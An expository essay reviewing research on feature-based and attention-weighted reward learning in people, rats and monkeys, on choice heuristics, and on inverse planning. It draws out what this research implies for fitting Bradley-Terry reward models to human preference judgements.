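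In Farashahi and colleagues' simulations, the feature-based learner usually did better at first, but the object-based learner eventually overtook it. It took longer to do so when features predicted reward well, when objects had more features and when the learning rate was low. Learning features is therefore better unless the world stays stable long enough for the object-based learner to overtake.

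### When people used features and when they used objects

Farashahi and colleagues tested these predictions on students at Dartmouth College. On each trial, a student chose between two objects and saw whether the choice earned a reward. The first two experiments used red and blue squares and triangles, and the reward probabilities changed without warning every 48 trials. There were four objects and four feature values (red, blue, square and triangle), so learning by feature did not reduce the number of values to learn. The features accurately predicted each object's reward in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2.

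Experiments 3 and 4 kept the probabilities fixed and combined shapes with patterns. One dimension carried some information about reward and the other little or none. The researchers measured how well features predicted reward by correlating each object's real probability with the best estimate from its features. The correlation was 0.57 in Experiment 3 and 0.76 in Experiment 4.

They fitted three feature-based and three object-based models to each student's choices. The simplest pair updated only the chosen option. A "coupled" pair also moved the value of the rejected option in the opposite direction, and another pair let unused values drift back to 0.5, which represents forgetting. The feature-based models predicted choices with

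P(choose A) = σ( w_shape · Δshape + w_colour · Δcolour + bias )

where each Δ is A's feature value minus B's and the bias is a preference for one side of the screen. Apart from the bias, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward. The last two columns show how many students each kind of model fitted better.

| Experiment | Reward probabilities | Do features predict reward? | Possible objects | Feature values | Feature-based | Object-based |
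|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing | Yes | 4 | 4 | 38 | 5 |
| 2 | Changing | Poorly | 4 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| 3 | Fixed | Partly | 9 | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| 4 | Fixed | Partly, but better | 16 | 8 | 19 | 6 |

The students also behaved in a way that only feature-based learning predicts. When an object gave a reward, students in the feature-based group became more likely to choose other objects that shared a feature with it, but students in the object-based group did not.

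In Experiments 3 and 4, the students stopped at intervals to estimate each object's chance of a reward, so the researchers could see how their strategy changed with practice. The researchers modeled these estimates as a mixture of the objects' real probabilities and the probabilities implied by their features. In Experiment 3, the share from the real probabilities rose from 0.32 in the first two rounds of estimates to 0.62 in the last two. In Experiment 4, it rose only from 0.17 to 0.24. People therefore seem to start by learning about features and move to learning about whole objects if the features mislead them and there are few enough objects to learn.

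Farashahi and colleagues conclude that people use features mainly to adapt quickly without losing precision. Experiment 1 shows that people learn by features even when it doesn't reduce the number of values they have to learn. But it doesn't show that the changing probabilities were the reason, because no experiment combined stable probabilities with features that fully predicted reward. The probabilities changed just as often in Experiment 2, where most students learned by objects. Experiment 4 had more objects than Experiment 3 and features that predicted reward better, so either difference could explain why students kept using features.

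The researchers excluded 20 of the 41 data sets from Experiment 2, 19 of them because the student did no better than chance. Feature-based learning earns less in that experiment, so excluding low scorers could have removed some of the students who used it. The researchers also fitted the excluded data and found no preference for either strategy. This makes such a bias less likely but doesn't rule it out, since people who guess a lot are hard to classify.

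### Whole objects are slightly quicker to judge

If people combine feature values at the moment of choice, choosing by features should take longer than recalling one value for each object. Farashahi, Rowe and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of learning strategy on response time during complex value-based learning*, tested this on the same four experiments. They labelled each trial as feature-based or object-based, depending on which model better predicted the student's choice. Choices typically took between 0.8 and 1 second, and were about 40 milliseconds faster on object-based trials.

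Practice doesn't seem to explain the difference in response times between the two strategies, although students became 300 to 400 milliseconds faster over a session and, in Experiment 3, shifted towards the object-based strategy at the same time. The difference was there throughout the sessions, and the researchers found no significant interaction between practice and strategy. It also remained on trials that the two models fitted equally well, so it doesn't seem to come from careless guessing on object-based trials. In Experiment 2, however, the direct comparison was not significant. The effect was small in every experiment, and other factors mattered more. For example, students took up to about 150 milliseconds longer when the two options were close in value.

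A detail in the 2018 paper also weakens the argument about speed. In Experiments 1 and 2, the two objects on offer could share a feature, as a red square and a red triangle do. The feature-based model fitted worst when it updated both features of the chosen object on those trials, so the researchers updated only the feature that differed. Four of the six possible pairs share a feature. If all pairs were equally common, a reward changed one feature value on two-thirds of trials and two on the rest. Students in Experiment 1 would then have gained fewer extra updates from learning features than the theory assumes.

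The labels for individual students are less certain than the overall pattern. Farashahi and colleagues report that 38% of learners in Experiment 1 were object-based, but the counts in the 2017 paper give 5 out of 43, or 12%. Both papers still find far more object-based learning in Experiment 2.

Such labels may also wrongly imply that people learn in only one way. Farashahi and colleagues built two neural networks that learn the values of objects and features at the same time. One adds the two kinds of signal together. The other uses whichever kind shows the larger difference between the options on that trial, and relies on it more in future if the choice is rewarded. Only the second network reproduced the results of all four experiments. This suggests that people learn both ways and switch between them, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers couldn't fit the networks to individual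 students' choices.

### Attention decides which features count

Twelve feature values are manageable, but most real objects have far more than three features, most of them irrelevant to reward. Niv, Daniel and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms*, proposed that people use attention to narrow down which features they learn about. Their results suggested that a network of areas towards the top and front of the brain selects the relevant features, and that trial and error updates the selection.

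Earlier studies had mostly inferred attention from people's choices, which makes it hard to show that attention explains those choices. In *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017) measured attention separately. Twenty-five participants played games of 25 trials in a brain scanner. On each trial, they chose one of three combinations of a face, a landmark and a tool. Only one of these dimensions affected reward in each game. If it was tools, for example, the combination with the wrench might be rewarded 75% of the time and each of the other two 25%. The participants had to find the relevant dimension and the most rewarding feature within it, and on average they fully learned 11 of 25 games.

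The researchers tracked how long each person looked at the face, the landmark and the tool. They also trained a program to recognise the patterns of brain activity that go with each category. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.34, so they multiplied them to get one attention weight φ per dimension. They then used these weights in a simple learning model:

V = φ_face·v_face + φ_landmark·v_landmark + φ_tool·v_tool

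δ = r − V

new v = old v + η · φ · δ

Here each v is the value of one feature, δ is the prediction error and η is the learning rate. Unlike Farashahi and colleagues' learner, this one calculates a single error for the whole combination and divides it among the features.

Suppose all values start at 0, η is 0.3, a choice is rewarded, and the person gave the tool 0.6 of their attention, the face 0.3 and the landmark 0.1. The tool's value rises by 0.18, the face's by 0.09 and the landmark's by 0.03. With equal attention, each would rise by 0.10. Attention also weights the values at the next choice. If it stays the same, the tool contributes 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108 to the value of any combination that contains it, compared with 0.033 under equal attention.

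Leong and colleagues compared four versions of the model, in which attention affected choice, learning, both or neither. The model predicted choices best for 21 of the 25 participants when attention affected both choice and learning. An engineer would naturally choose this version too, because if the attention weights are fixed, changing each value in proportion to φ·δ reduces the squared prediction error fastest.

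The same version matched the brain scans best. Its values tracked activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that other studies had linked to value. Its prediction errors tracked activity in the striatum, a deeper region where dopamine affects learning. This test isn't fully independent, because half of the attention measure came from the same scans.

People don't always narrow their attention as far as this experiment suggests. Its participants knew that only one dimension mattered and were told to ignore the others. In Farashahi and colleagues' experiments, feature-based learners gave more weight to the more informative feature but did not completely ignore the other.

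### What directs attention

Leong and colleagues also found that reward shapes attention. The dimension that people attended to most contained the most valuable feature on 61% of trials, and on 72% of the trials where their attention was most focused. They switched to another dimension on about a third of trials. People were more likely to switch when the best features in each dimension had similar values, and when recent trials, up to four back, had gone unrewarded. Frontal and parietal areas were more active on the trial when attention switched but not on the trials before it. This suggests that these areas carry out the switch and that the evidence for it builds up elsewhere.

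Two older theories disagree about where attention should go. Mackintosh's theory from 1975 directs it to the features that best predict reward, while Pearce and Hall's from 1980 directs it to the features a learner is least certain about. Both have experimental support, and they may describe different moments. A learner should look at what predicts reward when trying to get one now, and at what could explain the result after a surprise. Leong and colleagues separated eye movements made before the choice from those made while the result was on screen, and weighting the two separately improved the model slightly. However, this was a poor test of Pearce and Hall's theory, because the result appeared for only half a second and the least certain features were usually in the dimensions people had been told to ignore.

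More recent evidence suggests that people also direct attention deliberately, to find things out. In an experiment by Zhu, An and Ji (2026), reported in *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions*, participants arranged foods to work out a customer's tastes. Only two dimensions of the foods mattered, and participants didn't know which ones or how many. They typically tried several arrangements that varied one dimension, then moved on to a dimension they hadn't tested. Those who did this more often were more likely to get a full score, although better players may simply be more systematic. Moving to an untested dimension is hard to explain if attention only follows value, because that dimension has no learned value yet.

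Zhu and colleagues turned the strategy into a recommendation program that chooses a dimension, then features within it, and then an item. On data about films, music and beauty products, it lost less reward while learning than programs that searched items directly. This shows the strategy is efficient but isn't evidence about how people think.

Attention to a dimension can also outlast the features that it first picked out. *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* (2024) models a task in which each picture combines a shape with a line pattern:

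V = σ(θ) · (value of the line) + (1 − σ(θ)) · (value of the shape)

If someone has learned to give lines a weight of 0.8, that weight carries over when the experimenter introduces a new set of pictures. The person knows nothing about the new lines but already expects lines to matter. Because the weights for lines and shapes add up to 1, the person also pays less attention to shapes and will be slow to notice if shapes become important.

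Rats seem to learn in a similar way. In *Animal Learning in a Multidimensional Discrimination Task*, Aluisi, Rubinchik and Morris (2018) combined places, smells and sights into single cues and explained the rats' learning by how the rats divided their attention between these dimensions. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* (2025) applies Leong and colleagues' four models to rats, using head movements as one measure of what a rat is attending to.

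### Finding a feature in the brain

These models fit behaviour, but that doesn't mean the brain stores a value for each feature and adds them up. Brain recordings can help test this, though they are easy to overinterpret. Leong and colleagues decoded from brain activity whether someone was attending to a face. This shows that the activity contains information about faces, but the decoding would work just as well if faces had no effect on the person's choice. To show that the brain computes value from a feature, researchers need evidence that a value signal depends on that feature, that the dependence changes when the feature's importance changes, and that altering the signal alters the choice.

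Activity in the prefrontal cortex tracked a value that depended on attention, which goes beyond decoding. But it was the total value, so the result doesn't show separate components. Leong and colleagues also describe a 2011 food experiment by Hare and others that comes closer, because the experimenters changed a feature's importance. When they drew people's attention to health, activity in the same area responded more strongly to how healthy each food was, and people made healthier choices. But the instruction could have affected choices by some other route, with the brain signal merely reflecting the result.

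### Rewards whose weights are needs

Food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, so some of the weights in an animal's reward have to change from hour to hour. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment in which rats learned to associate one lever with pleasant sugar juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. The experimenters then put the rats into a state they had never experienced, which mimics severe salt deprivation. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before tasting salt in that state.

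A learner that stores one value per lever can't do this. Suppose the sugar lever has a value of 1, the salt lever has a value of −1, and deprivation raises the real worth of salt to 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learner would have to taste the salt seven times before it valued the salt lever more than the sugar lever, and it would have no reason to go near the salt lever.

Millidge and colleagues propose that the brain splits reward into types, or bases, such as food, water and salt:

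r = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … + mₙrₙ

Each rᵢ is the amount of one type, and mᵢ is the animal's current need for it. The animal learns a separate value Vᵢ for each type from its own prediction error,

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next state) − Vᵢ(current state)

which extends the earlier rule to include expected future rewards, discounted by γ. When the animal has to choose, it combines the values using its needs at that moment:

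V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + … + mₙVₙ

In the rat example, the rat has learned that one lever brings one unit of sugar and the other brings one unit of salt. With needs of 1 for sugar and −1 for salt, the levers are worth 1 and −1. When the need for salt rises to 3, the salt lever is immediately worth 3, and no stored value has to change.

This is a linear reward with weights set by the body. The stored values are closely related to Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, which add up how much of each feature a policy will collect. In both cases, new weights give a new total without new experience.

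Each Vᵢ describes what the animal will collect if it keeps behaving as it did while learning, so Millidge and colleagues go too far when they write that the method instantly gives the optimal values for any combination of needs. If an animal always turned left at a junction to reach food and never turned right, where there is water, its stored value of the junction for water is zero. When it gets thirsty, multiplying zero by a large need still gives zero, although water is one turn away. The method works for the rats because they had learned about both levers and only had to choose between them.

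Some evidence suggests that animals learn little about rewards they don't currently need. Fish that first encountered a stimulus while hungry later chose it much more often than an equally palatable one they had encountered while full. Millidge and colleagues therefore also consider a version in which the need multiplies the prediction error, giving mᵢδᵢ. This slows learning about unneeded rewards, but if the need were exactly zero, the animal would learn nothing about that reward and would have no value to reweight later. But the rats must have learned something about the salt lever before they needed salt.

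Other explanations also fit the rats' behaviour. An animal could plan ahead using a model of what each lever does, or it could store how often it expects to visit each state and multiply those figures by the current rewards. The second approach, called the successor representation, needs much more memory than reward bases. For a grid of 36 squares, it takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, while three reward bases take 3 × 36 = 108. However, reward bases can only handle changes in the importance of types of reward the animal already tracks. If one particular square became dangerous, an animal using the successor representation could take account of it immediately, but one using reward bases couldn't.

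### Nineteen dopamine neurons

The standard theory treats the activity of dopamine neurons as a single prediction error for all kinds of reward, so these neurons are the obvious place to look for separate errors. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from a monkey that saw five pictures, each predicting a certain amount of juice or banana. If every neuron carried the same overall error, a neuron that responded strongly to the picture for the most juice should also respond strongly to the one for the most banana. Across 19 neurons, the correlation between the two responses was close to zero. One neuron even fired less than usual when the monkey saw the picture for the larger amount of banana, which was the monkey's second-favourite reward.

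All 19 neurons responded to the overall value of the reward. In seven of them, the response also depended significantly on whether the reward was juice or banana. With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such neuron. Most neurons responded to both juice and banana instead of specialising in one, so no neuron can simply be labelled "food". Millidge and colleagues show by simulation that a network can still learn the right values from such mixed responses. This is a biological version of the rotation problem in personal reward models, where the total can be right even if no single component matches a quality people have a name for.

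The evidence comes from only 19 neurons in one monkey, and Millidge and colleagues call it preliminary. The monkey also wanted both rewards throughout, so the recordings can't provide the central test, which is whether the signals change when an animal has had enough banana but is still thirsty.

### Other reasons for neurons to differ

Dopamine neurons could also differ because each one receives information about different features of the situation. The Transmitter describes how Ben Engelhard recorded dopamine neurons in mice that were finding their way through a virtual environment, and how the results puzzled the theorist Nathaniel Daw, who first advised fitting them to the standard model. The feature-specific model that followed starts from a value that is a weighted sum of features, V = w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ. The overall prediction error then splits exactly into n parts:

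δᵢ = r/n + wᵢ · ( γ·fᵢ(next state) − fᵢ(current state) )

Adding up the parts gives r + γV(next state) − V(current state), which is the standard prediction error. Before the reward arrives, r is zero and each neuron follows its own feature, such as the mouse's position or a cue on the left. When the reward comes, all the neurons receive the same r and respond more alike. The model therefore explains why neurons respond so differently on the way to a reward, while keeping a single overall error.

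Feature-by-feature learning splits the prediction of reward but not the reward itself, so it doesn't explain how a thirsty animal can suddenly value water more. Reward bases can explain this because they split the reward into types that the animal can reweight.

*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) reports visual signals in dopamine neurons that connect to one part of the striatum, and calls these signals consistent with the feature-specific model. That part receives visual input and responds to sights before any training, as the model requires. But the paper also notes that the signals could come from the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, without passing through the circuits that learn value. In that case, researchers could decode a visual feature from these neurons even though it was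 not part of a value prediction.

Other findings make it even harder to infer a component of value from a varied response. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports that groups of dopamine neurons signal what was unexpected about an event, which need not be its value. A Boston College article by Rosenberg describes a study by Brown and colleagues in which dopamine across the striatum encoded errors in an animal's path towards a goal, separately from value. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that individual neurons combined signals about reward and behaviour. Avvisati and colleagues interpret some of the variety as distributional coding, in which some neurons encode higher reward predictions than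 others and together represent the range of possible rewards instead of just the average.

Researchers could distinguish between some of these accounts by suppressing the dopamine neurons that respond most to food cues while a hungry and thirsty animal learns which cues predict food and which predict water. If different neurons carry errors for different types of reward, the animal should learn less about food than about water. If the neurons differ only in optimism, the suppression should affect both about equally.

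## What if people do not weigh all the features?

In the Bradley-Terry model, a judge weights every feature consistently, adds them up and then makes a random error. Real judges may not work this way. Leong and colleagues' participants learned and chose mainly by what they were paying attention to, and someone comparing two long answers may never reach the references. Some psychologists also doubt that people add features up.

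### Choosing without adding

Tversky (1972) proposed in *Elimination by aspects* that people choose by ruling options out. An aspect is a desirable property that an option either has or lacks, such as a rent below £1,000. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with important ones more likely to be picked, and rejects every option that lacks it. They repeat this with other aspects until one option remains.

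Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, described an even simpler rule, called take-the-best, for guessing facts such as which of two German cities has more people. The person goes through the cues in order of reliability and stops at the first one that favours either city. If no earlier cue has decided the choice and only one city has a football team in the top league, they choose that city, regardless of the later cues. The football cue is right in 87% of the pairs it separates. In simulations, take-the-best matched or beat multiple regression and four other ways of adding up the cues, although Keeney and Raiffa had called a related procedure "naively simple".

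Labellers often have to guess facts, which is different from saying which answer they prefer. Someone who can't check two medical answers may guess which is correct from a single cue, such as a journal citation.

### Three people, three favourites

In the table below, A and B are the answers from the example at the start, and C is new.

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth | Reward with weights 2, 1 and 0.5 |
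|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Ada, Bill and Cleo all rank accuracy first, then brevity, then warmth. Ada adds up the features using the weights shown and chooses C. Bill uses take-the-best, so he looks only at accuracy and chooses A. Cleo uses elimination by aspects and requires at least 0.6 on every feature. Only B meets all three requirements, so she chooses B regardless of the order in which she checks the features.

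A learner that assumes a weighted sum can explain Bill's choice by raising the weight on accuracy. With the other weights at 1 and 0.5, any accuracy weight above 2.75 is enough. But at a weight of 3, the learner would predict that Bill will accept a small loss of accuracy for a large gain in brevity, which he would never do.

Cleo's choice causes more trouble. Writing a, b and c for the weights on accuracy, brevity and warmth, B beats A only if

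a < 2b + ⅔c

and B beats C only if

a > 2b + 4c

Both can be true only if c is negative. The fitted reward therefore penalizes warmth, even though Cleo rejects any answer without enough of it. With a very light penalty on squared weights, the fitted weights are in the ratio −0.3 to 0.6 to −1, so the reward penalizes accuracy too. A policy trained on that reward would write brief, cold, inaccurate answers, all of which Cleo would reject.

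### How often do people choose this way?

People ignore a lot of information. Todd (2005) cites research by Saad and Russo in which people looking for an apartment checked only 6 of the 25 facts available. The result doesn't show how they combined those six, and they may well have added them up.

Evidence for particular shortcuts is more mixed. Gigerenzer and Goldstein showed in simulations that take-the-best would work, but they assumed for the simulations that people use it. They also report experiments in which one part of the rule, choosing the city you have heard of over the one you haven't, predicted 90% to 100% of individual choices. But tests with gambles have contradicted the priority heuristic, another rule that considers one feature at a time. Eye-tracking research on choices between several options suggests that people change strategy to suit the task.

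Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, review how far people's choices obey consistency principles such as transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). They argue that many violations are related, which suggests that common habits of choice produce them. A designer can't assume that one rule describes every judge, or even the same judge on short and long answers.

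### What a weighted sum can imitate

A weighted sum can reproduce many of these rules. If every feature is a yes or a no, weights of 4, 2 and 1 give the same choices as take-the-best, because each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. A designer can also imitate Cleo, provided they already know her tests, by adding a feature that equals 1 when an answer passes all of them and 0 otherwise, much as ProRubric groups criteria.

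Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, showed that elimination by aspects follows if each aspect has its own random utility, drawn independently from an extreme value distribution (the family that includes the Gumbel). The multinomial logit, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options, is a special case. Someone who eliminates options can therefore look like someone maximising a reward that changes from one choice to the next.

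However, the randomness belongs to the aspects and not to whole options, which matters when two options have most of their aspects in common. For two options, elimination by aspects gives the same formula as an earlier model by Frank Restle, which the university slides *Heuristic Choice Models* set out:

P(A over B) = (weight of aspects only A has) / (weight of aspects that only one of them has)

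A standard example is a person choosing between trips to Paris and Rome. Each city has a weight of 100, and a one-dollar discount has a weight of 1. The person always chooses Paris with the discount over Paris without it, but chooses discounted Paris over Rome only 101 times in 201. The Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce both results. If the discount adds 5 to the reward, the model predicts that the person chooses discounted Paris over full-price Paris 99% of the time, but also over Rome 99% of the time.

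Preference data can have the same problem. If two drafts differ only by a typo, a judge might choose the clean one 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this implies that a typo lowers the score by 2.9 points, more than Ada's score changes across the whole range of accuracy. But the same typo might hardly matter when the judge compares two very different answers. A developer who mixes near-identical rewrites with ordinary pairs may therefore give small flaws far too much weight.

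Some consistent decision rules cannot be reproduced by any weighted sum of features. In an earlier paper on intransitive preferences, Tversky imagined three job applicants with scores for intelligence and experience, here 2 and 6 for X, 3 and 4 for Y, and 4 and 2 for Z. The employer picks the more intelligent of two applicants if their intelligence scores differ by more than 1 point, and otherwise the more experienced. X therefore beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these three choices gives all three applicants the same reward, which implies that the employer has no preference, even though the employer would make the same choices every time. Manzini and Mariotti (2011), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, identified which patterns of choices such threshold rules can produce, so researchers can test for them.

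### Not caring and not noticing

Suppose two answers are identical except that one has real references and the other has invented ones. A judge who never checks references chooses each answer half of the time, and so does a judge who checks them but doesn't mind if they are invented. The learner therefore gives real references a weight of zero in both cases, even though the first judge might be appalled to learn that they had approved invented references.

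Partial attention has a similar effect. If a judge notices a feature with probability q, and the answers differ by d on that feature alone, then

P(judge prefers the better answer) = q · σ(w·d) + (1 − q) · ½

With a weight of 2, a difference of 1 and a 50% chance of noticing, the probability is 0.69. A fully attentive judge with a weight of 0.8 gives the same probability. Larger differences can separate the two explanations. At a difference of 3, the probability is 0.75 for the judge who notices half the time and 0.92 for the attentive one. This works only if the chance of noticing stays the same, and larger differences are usually easier to notice. If the judge never notices the feature, no number of comparisons will reveal its weight.

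### Attention-aware inverse planning

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) treat the reward as known and instead estimate what a driver pays attention to.

The simulated car drives up a grid. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 or 2 for each move, 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty of its own, but it gives the car a 40% chance of slipping sideways, possibly into an obstacle.

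Before setting off, the driver forms a simplified picture of the road, C, which contains only some of the objects. The driver then plans perfectly, as if nothing else existed. The probability of each picture is proportional to

exp( V(C) − |C| + λ_ice·n_ice + λ_cone·n_cone + λ_parked·n_parked )

Here V(C) is the reward the plan would earn on the full road, |C| is the number of objects in the picture, and each n counts one kind of object in it. Each λ represents a driver's habit of attending to or ignoring one kind of object. A driver from North Dakota might have a positive λ for ice, and one from southern California a negative one.

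In an invented example, noticing a patch of ice saves 4 points on average, so the log odds of noticing it are 4 − 1 + λ_ice. A driver with no bias notices the patch 95% of the time, and one with a λ_ice of −10 almost never does. If noticing it saves 40 points instead, the driver with a λ_ice of −10 nearly always notices it, but one with a λ_ice of −100 still doesn't. Banerjee and colleagues' example follows the same pattern. A driver with a moderate bias crosses one patch and avoids a second, while a driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

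The comparison with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning used 100 generated trips by a driver with a λ of −10 for ice. The ordinary method assumes that the driver sees everything, so it has to explain the driver's behavior on ice as a preference. It started with the true reward and could add bonuses for driving on ice, change the driver's randomness, and change how much the driver discounts the future. The best fit was still poor. The original driver used two patches between the cones about equally often, but the fitted driver used the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes missed the goal.

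The comparison favours the attention model because that model generated the data and the ordinary method had only a few bonuses to work with. A reward with a separate value for every move in every square could reproduce how often the driver visits each square on this map, but it would be useless on any other road, where an estimate of the driver's attention could still apply.

What people pay attention to is not always easy to infer from their behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with attention biases between −50 and 50, and recorded 125 trips for each. They recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but not the one for parked cars. Overlooking a parked car carries such a large penalty that most drivers notice it whatever their bias, so their behaviour contains little information about that bias.

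In a more realistic simulator, the method used 80 short trips, or about 12 minutes of driving, to recover three biases about how other vehicles move. The trips used ten real traffic scenes, but the drivers whose biases it estimated were again simulated. Each driver attended to the same single vehicle throughout a trip. Banerjee and colleagues leave testing on human behaviour and estimating rewards and attention together to future work. Learning rewards requires this joint estimation, which runs into the problem of the unread references.

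Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman apply the same general idea to people who have false beliefs, plan badly or choose inconsistently over time. Modelling these errors helps if the model is roughly right, but a wrong model may lead the learner to treat a real preference as a mistake.

### How people work out what others want

People face the same problem when they watch each other choose. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) found that children's guesses about what others prefer fit a model from economics. The model adds up the utilities of an option's features, turns the totals into choice probabilities with the logit formula, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the utilities from choices.

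In one of the experiments they analysed, by Kushnir and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys. The children then chose which of three toys the puppet liked, and repeated the task with new toys.

| Share of target toys in the box | Chance that an indifferent puppet takes five | Times children picked the target, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
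| 100% | 100% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 3% | 1.29 |
| 18% | 0.02% | 1.67 |

Children took the puppet's choices as a stronger sign of liking when those choices were less likely to be accidental. The model's mean squared error was 0.008. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, a puppet chose toy A over toy C all five times, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. Although the puppet had picked B more often, 86% of the four-year-olds inferred that it preferred A.

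Children also have to learn that tastes differ. In a study by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult enjoyed raw broccoli and disliked crackers, then asked for food. Only one of eight 14-month-olds offered broccoli, compared with 18 of 26 children aged 18 months. Lucas and colleagues suggest that it is reasonable to assume everyone wants the same thing until enough evidence accumulates.

In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested adults on many more choices. They gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices between bags of sweets or sets of electric shocks, and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking (or tolerance) for item X. Choosing X alone over four other single sweets is strong evidence of a liking for X. Choosing a bag with X and three other sweets over a bag with one sweet is weak evidence, because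 almost anyone would do it. An additive logit model with no fitted parameters had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the average human ranking for sweets and 0.90 for shocks.

A rival model predicted the rankings directly from surface facts about each choice, such as how many options the person had turned down. Its correlations on held-out choices were 0.77 and 0.69. A version less prone to overfitting reached 0.85 and 0.88, which made it nearly as good as the full model for shocks. In that condition, the best single fact out of ten matched the rankings of 21 of the 39 remaining students better than the full model did. That fact was chosen separately for each student after the answers were known, but the result suggests that some people take shortcuts when they infer preferences too.

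These models of human observers share machine reward learning's main assumptions, which are that utilities add up and that choices are noisy but favour the better option. Jern and colleagues also found that people don't expect others to maximise utility perfectly. The main difference is that people start with expectations about what others like and draw conclusions from a handful of choices, while a reward model usually fits its weights to thousands of pairs.

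The experiments tested observers, so they don't show that choosers really add up features. Lucas and colleagues tried a version of their model in which children assume that others eliminate by aspects, and it fitted worse. If someone like Cleo really eliminates options, a human observer may misread her in the same way a machine might. The experiments also used a few clearly visible items, so observers had little reason to wonder what the chooser had missed. Lucas and colleagues warn that if the chooser uses a feature the child doesn't find salient, the child may attribute the choice to another feature that tends to occur with it.

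### What to ask a judge, and what to record

Asking people about features directly is the best-tested remedy, and it sped up learning in experiments by Basu and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues. But a judge who overlooked the invented references wouldn't mention them, and Peng and colleagues' method would then push the weight on that feature towards zero. Asking "Did you check the references?" separately from "Did they matter?" would avoid this, but neither group's experiments included such a question.

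Recording attention is less well tested as a way to learn rewards. Leong and colleagues used attention measures to improve predictions in a laboratory game, but they did not train a reward model. Driver-monitoring systems already use gaze and reaction times. For written answers, a developer could record which passages a judge scrolled past or whether they opened a link, and be less confident in a zero weight for any feature the judge never saw. However, a judge may look at a passage without taking it in.

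A developer could also point out the difference and ask again. If the judge switches to the answer with real references, the judge probably missed the difference the first time. But the prompt could also make references seem more important, as the health instruction may have done in Hare's food experiment. A control group with a prompt about an irrelevant feature would show how often people switch just because they were asked again.

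A developer can test whether judges add up features by asking them whether anything would rule an answer out, and by including some sets of three answers like A, B and C. If many judges choose B, the weighted sum is the wrong rule for them, and the developer should not use a negative weight on warmth in training.
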